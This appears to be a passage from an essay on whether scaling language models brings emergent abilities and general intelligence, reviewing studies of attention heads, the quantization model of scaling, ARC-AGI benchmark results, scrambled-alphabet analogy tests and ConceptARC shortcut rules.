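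The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to make a prediction. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token the model needed to copy. To test whether this change caused the rise, Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy of the model on the earlier one. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did. They suggest that more heads help because each gives the model another chance to find the right pattern.

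This is good evidence that some abilities arrive suddenly, and it includes a mechanism. But the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so the finding may not explain how a model learns to write a proof. The jumps also happened during training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about differences between models of different sizes. Both can be right, since the average over many runs may improve smoothly while each run improves in jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in how the model works.

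### How small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how loss can follow a regular law even if abilities arrive in jumps. They suppose that a model learns in separate pieces, each a fact or skill that it either has or lacks. Some pieces are useful on almost every page and others very rarely. If the model learns the most useful pieces first, each new one lowers the average loss by less than the one before. When there are thousands of pieces, the individual drops are too small to see.

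The shape of the curve depends on how quickly usefulness declines from one piece to the next. If the k-th most useful piece matters with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^(α+1), then after a model has learned n pieces, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1 ÷ n^α, a power law like those of Kaplan and colleagues. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set proportional to 1 ÷ k^(α+1). Networks learned each subtask suddenly, at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

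The Pythia models have a measured exponent of about 0.083. If the theory applies, learning ten times as many pieces reduces the remaining removable loss by only about 17 per cent. This is relevant to nost's worry that the important abilities might lie in the last part of the loss, which is too expensive to remove. A small improvement in loss could reflect a very large number of new skills, but each would be rarer than the ones before, and the rare skills may not be the ones that matter.

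Real text fits the theory only loosely. Only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. For most, the loss improved at several model sizes, perhaps because most predictions depend on several skills at once. Later work supports the general idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that splitting a model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

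### A heap of calculators

Even if scale does bring new abilities, Krakauer and colleagues, including the Mitchell who revived the first-step fallacy, doubt that this amounts to intelligence. They compare language models to a calculator, which contains many efficient procedures and has long been better than people at arithmetic, but cannot draw an analogy between two of its procedures or modify one to do a new job. A mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but can explain many things with a few ideas. They call this doing "more with less" and reserve the term emergent intelligence for it. In their view, language models show emergent capability at best.

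They also object to calling every sudden gain emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its final line, but nobody would call its behaviour emergent. They require a reorganisation inside the system that allows a simpler description of it, just as engineers can describe water by its pressure and flow without tracking the molecules. Test scores alone can't show that such a reorganisation has happened.

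Some of the evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for now exists. Baherwani and colleagues explained a few simple abilities by a handful of attention patterns, which is a much shorter description than a list of millions of parameters. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a test based on synergy, meaning information that the parts of a system hold jointly but not separately. For example, seeing one of two coins doesn't reveal whether they match, but seeing both does. They describe experiments in which trained models had a synergistic core in their middle layers and untrained models had none. Disabling the core damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling other parts did. A set of separate calculators would not behave like this. But a model whose parts work closely together may still lack the compact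 ideas that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind.

The comparison with a calculator is becoming less accurate as a description of what language models do. A user can show a model a few examples of a task and have it continue, which no calculator allows. The OpenAI model that overturned the accepted view of Erdős's unit-distance problem had to work out what was worth calculating. A defender could reply that the model did "more with more", since it had an enormous stock of procedures and a great deal of compute. That is a fair point about efficiency, but general intelligence can be inefficient as long as it can adapt old methods to unfamiliar tasks. This ability is the part of the distinction that matters for the continuum claim, and experiments on analogy test it more directly than the size of a model's repertoire does.

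### Jumps, smooth curves and the continuum claim

Whether the jumps are real or a mirage, the result would partly help and partly hurt both the supporters of scaling and the critics. If the jumps are real, more of the same training brings abilities that smaller models did not have at all, and a model's failure today is weak evidence about the limits of its method. Anyone who had treated Word in Context as such a limit in 2020 would have been wrong. But the supporters can't safely extrapolate either, because the next ability might need twice the compute or a thousand times as much, and Du and colleagues say explicitly that there may be no further thresholds to cross.

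Forecasts would be more reliable if abilities improved smoothly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted, with an average error of about two percentage points. However, they fitted their curves only to models that were already at least five points above chance, so the method works once an ability has begun to appear. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and note that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. Even a perfect forecast would cover only the tasks that someone has measured, so it would not show where progress will stop.

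The continuum claim doesn't depend on smoothness, since progress can reach the same point through sudden jumps or gradual improvement. The link between loss and abilities supplies part of the reason that Dreyfus asked for, but the theory of Michaud and colleagues also suggests where progress might stop. Under this theory, a model learns skills in order of how often they help it predict its training text. Pretraining at any scale would therefore never teach a skill that doesn't help with that text, unless the model could assemble it from skills it had learned for other purposes.

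## From many abilities to general intelligence

In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 already had enough abilities to count as an early AGI. They had spent months working with a pre-release version of the model. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. Bubeck and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that has these capabilities at or above the human level.

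GPT-4 might have seen the answers to standard benchmarks in training, so the group made up odd tasks instead. They asked it to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line of the proof rhyming, and it did. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams by coordinates, and the result was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 had not copied the code, they gave it an altered version with the horn missing and asked it to put the horn back, which it did in the right place.

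"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called GPT-4 only an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI because the model had clear limits. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92, it answered 88, and it got the sum right only when it wrote out the steps. It was bad at tasks that required planning an answer before writing it. It also could not retain what it learned from experience, though the definition of intelligence the paper adopted includes learning from experience.

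The group admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat it because the public had access only to a later version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for safety and which behaved differently. Even if every demonstration was genuine, hand-picked successes are weak evidence of how often the model failed at similar tasks.

By 2026 some academics were making the claim without the qualification. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued in a *Nature* essay that the evidence clearly shows AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of their evidence was success in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people had reported that much weaker programs passed too, such as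 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which exploited its judges' gullibility. They also recalled an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded from this that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

Their argument is strongest on what a test score predicts. They cite a comparison in which language models and people often gave the same verdict on the reliability of a news source, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting and the people did not. A test made up of easy cases would miss this difference, which would matter in harder ones. Their argument is weaker on mathematics. They attribute the solutions of some of Erdős's problems to recombining known techniques, and add that some problems stay open because few people have tried them. That can't be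 said of the Riemann hypothesis, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of it working with Claude.

### Chollet's test and its successors

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no list of skills could settle the matter. A developer can buy skill at any fixed task, chess included, with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, and averaged over many tasks,

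intelligence = skill reached × how far the task departs from what the system has met ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

If two students both score 90 per cent on a test, one after two lessons and the other after two hundred, they are equally skilled, but the first is the better learner. If intelligence is measured by how little practice a learner needs, a language model with thousands of abilities might not be very intelligent, because it has had more practice than any person could get in many lifetimes.

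Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, each grid has green lines on a black background, and the change is to turn the black areas enclosed by the lines yellow. Most people see the rule at once. The puzzles assume little more than a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

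For several years language models did badly on these puzzles. Then Chollet and colleagues tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Chollet called its result "a genuine breakthrough". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set of the same puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for machines, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

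| Test | Earlier scores | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 2024: 76% at low effort, 88% at high effort | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025: 3%; Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025: 37.6% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best model, March 2026: 0.51%; GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 7.78% | 100% on an adapted setup, 70.3% on the standard one |

The 2025 scores on ARC-AGI-2 come from Chollet and colleagues and from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest ones, except the 70.3 per cent score, which Faisal reports.

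A high score on the static puzzles is not, by itself, conclusive evidence of general intelligence. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored almost 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, roughly matching the best commercial model of a year earlier. Specialised training can evidently raise scores even on a test designed to resist it.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for, because it consists of small games that the player has to work out by playing. At each step, the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

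ARC Prize runs each leading model in up to two ways. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had argued in July 2026 for testing models this way because ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex already work like that. An earlier setup had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the game record, which made it hard for the model to learn from its earlier moves.

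OpenAI had a good point, because human players can remember their thoughts between moves, and the adapted setup contains nothing specific to these games. The higher score is therefore the better estimate of what the whole system can do. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the "AGI era" on the basis of that score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* holds that an AGI should manage with the standard setup too. No model does so yet, and the best score with that setup is about 80 per cent, from Claude Fable 5.2.

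In July, Zeng and colleagues brought older Claude models to 99 per cent on the public games by instructing them to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. By September, ARC Prize had observed GPT-6 Astra planning several moves ahead with the symbolic descriptions that Marcus found vindicating, written in a shorthand it had invented. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

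The model uses its experience of the game efficiently, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet had in mind, but it is expensive to run. Its best run cost about 19,000 dollars, while a human tester earned about 13 dollars per game. The score also leaves out everything the model learned before it saw the game. The test's designers try to make that knowledge useless by keeping the games unfamiliar, but they can't be sure how well this works.

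In 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, does not think this has happened. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, it calls GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize also says in the post that it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not simply changing its criteria after the fact. According to Faisal, its next test, due in early 2027, is supposed to require genuinely new ideas. Many ordinary people might find that hard too, and then the test would not measure the gap Chollet described.

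### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Mitchell herself tested language models on a simpler kind of puzzle. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems like this and on several other kinds of analogy, without being trained for them. They concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged.

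But the web is full of alphabets in the usual order. To separate reasoning from recall, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore created counterfactual tasks, which are familiar problems with unfamiliar material. Suppose the alphabet begins *m, q, a, t, z*. If *mqa* changes to *mqt*, then *qat* should change to *qaz*, since *z* now follows *t*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will say *qau*. People did about as well on such problems as with the usual alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Evidence of this sort would make language models a case of the first-step fallacy.

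Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that the models might understand the analogy but lose track of positions in the unfamiliar alphabet. Finding the letter after *t* requires counting along a list, which language models were bad at. A model performed better when it could run code to do the counting. Looking up a letter is not what makes the problem an analogy, though critics could answer that the code still solved part of the problem.

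A retest in November 2026 gives the reply more support. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. The relevant letters were neighbours in half the problems and two places apart in the rest, as *a*, *c* and *e* are in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99 per cent of the first kind right and 97 per cent of the second. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, got 59 and 30 per cent. People in an earlier study averaged 51.5 per cent on the second kind.

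So a language model can pass Mitchell's check, but not all of them do. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B averaged 63 per cent overall but solved just 3 per cent of the problems that involved repairing a sequence with letters two places apart. Long and colleagues used one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, all from the benchmark that Webb's group had built for its reply, so newer models may have been trained on similar problems.

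### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule that would fail on the next one. To check for this, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles in Chollet's format, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". They asked three reasoning models to state the rule behind each answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had written.

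In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each colour as a digit, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the digits that occur least often, sorting them by size and taking the second smallest. This rule happened to fit all the examples and give the right answer, but it treats arbitrary codes as quantities and would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

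When o3 worked from text and could run code, it solved about 76 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because people saw pictures, and might also have used the digits if they had been given only digits. The researchers also could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct answers.

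Accuracy could also understate what a model understood. When the models saw pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29 per cent, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It often understood the rule but failed to draw the result correctly.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested for shortcuts using models' behaviour rather than their explanations. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, because a wrong rule may happen to work on one grid but probably not on all ten. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It solved 63 per cent of the grids overall. If it had either found a puzzle's rule and solved all ten grids or missed the rule and solved none, the three figures would have been the same.

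Part of the shortfall may come from errors in drawing the grids. A model that found every rule but drew one grid in ten wrongly would get all ten right in only 35 per cent of the puzzles. Better evidence for partial rules comes from a tiny network that the researchers trained on the puzzles alone. It solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples of each rule, and in 58 per cent when given 24, which was more than any of the language models. Three examples were too few for it to pin down the rule, and Chollet defines a lack of intelligence as needing many more examples than a person does.

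Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations inside the models even when the pictures differed. This suggests that the models form real abstractions, though the researchers did not show that the models use them to find their answers. Neither study included the models that now lead ARC Prize's list. Those models would have difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 with a rule that only happened to fit, because a player acts on the rule repeatedly and quickly discovers when it is wrong.

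### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell brought these worries together in June 2026 in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review. She argues that language models are excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at others that look much the same, whereas a person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

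Inferring general intelligence from a long list of successes assumes that success on the listed tasks predicts success on similar tasks not on the list, and jaggedness means that this assumption fails. Mitchell adds that jobs are more than bundles of separate tasks. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there was a shortage of them.

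Her explanation for the jaggedness has held up less well than the observation itself. She thinks it arguably comes from the limits of systems trained to imitate language, since people actively seek information and have bodies, while language models passively predict the next token. Yet a game in ARC-AGI-3 can't be won passively, and three months after the essay GPT-6 Astra was exploring those games more efficiently than most people. Language models can also make some use of a body. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same model leads a separate robotics test with a score of 79, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Failing 39 of 100 attempts in a simulation would be a poor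 record for a person, but a chess computer could not have attempted the tasks.

Some of the remaining gaps are unexpected. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50, so the decline may be noise, but there is no sign of the improvement seen in games and mathematics over the same months. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

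A jagged profile of abilities is compatible with the continuum claim if more of the same methods fill in the gaps. On ARC-AGI-3, they filled the gap within six months, helped by a setup that let the models remember their reasoning. Research judgement may take longer, because it lacks the quick checks that reinforcement learning depends on.
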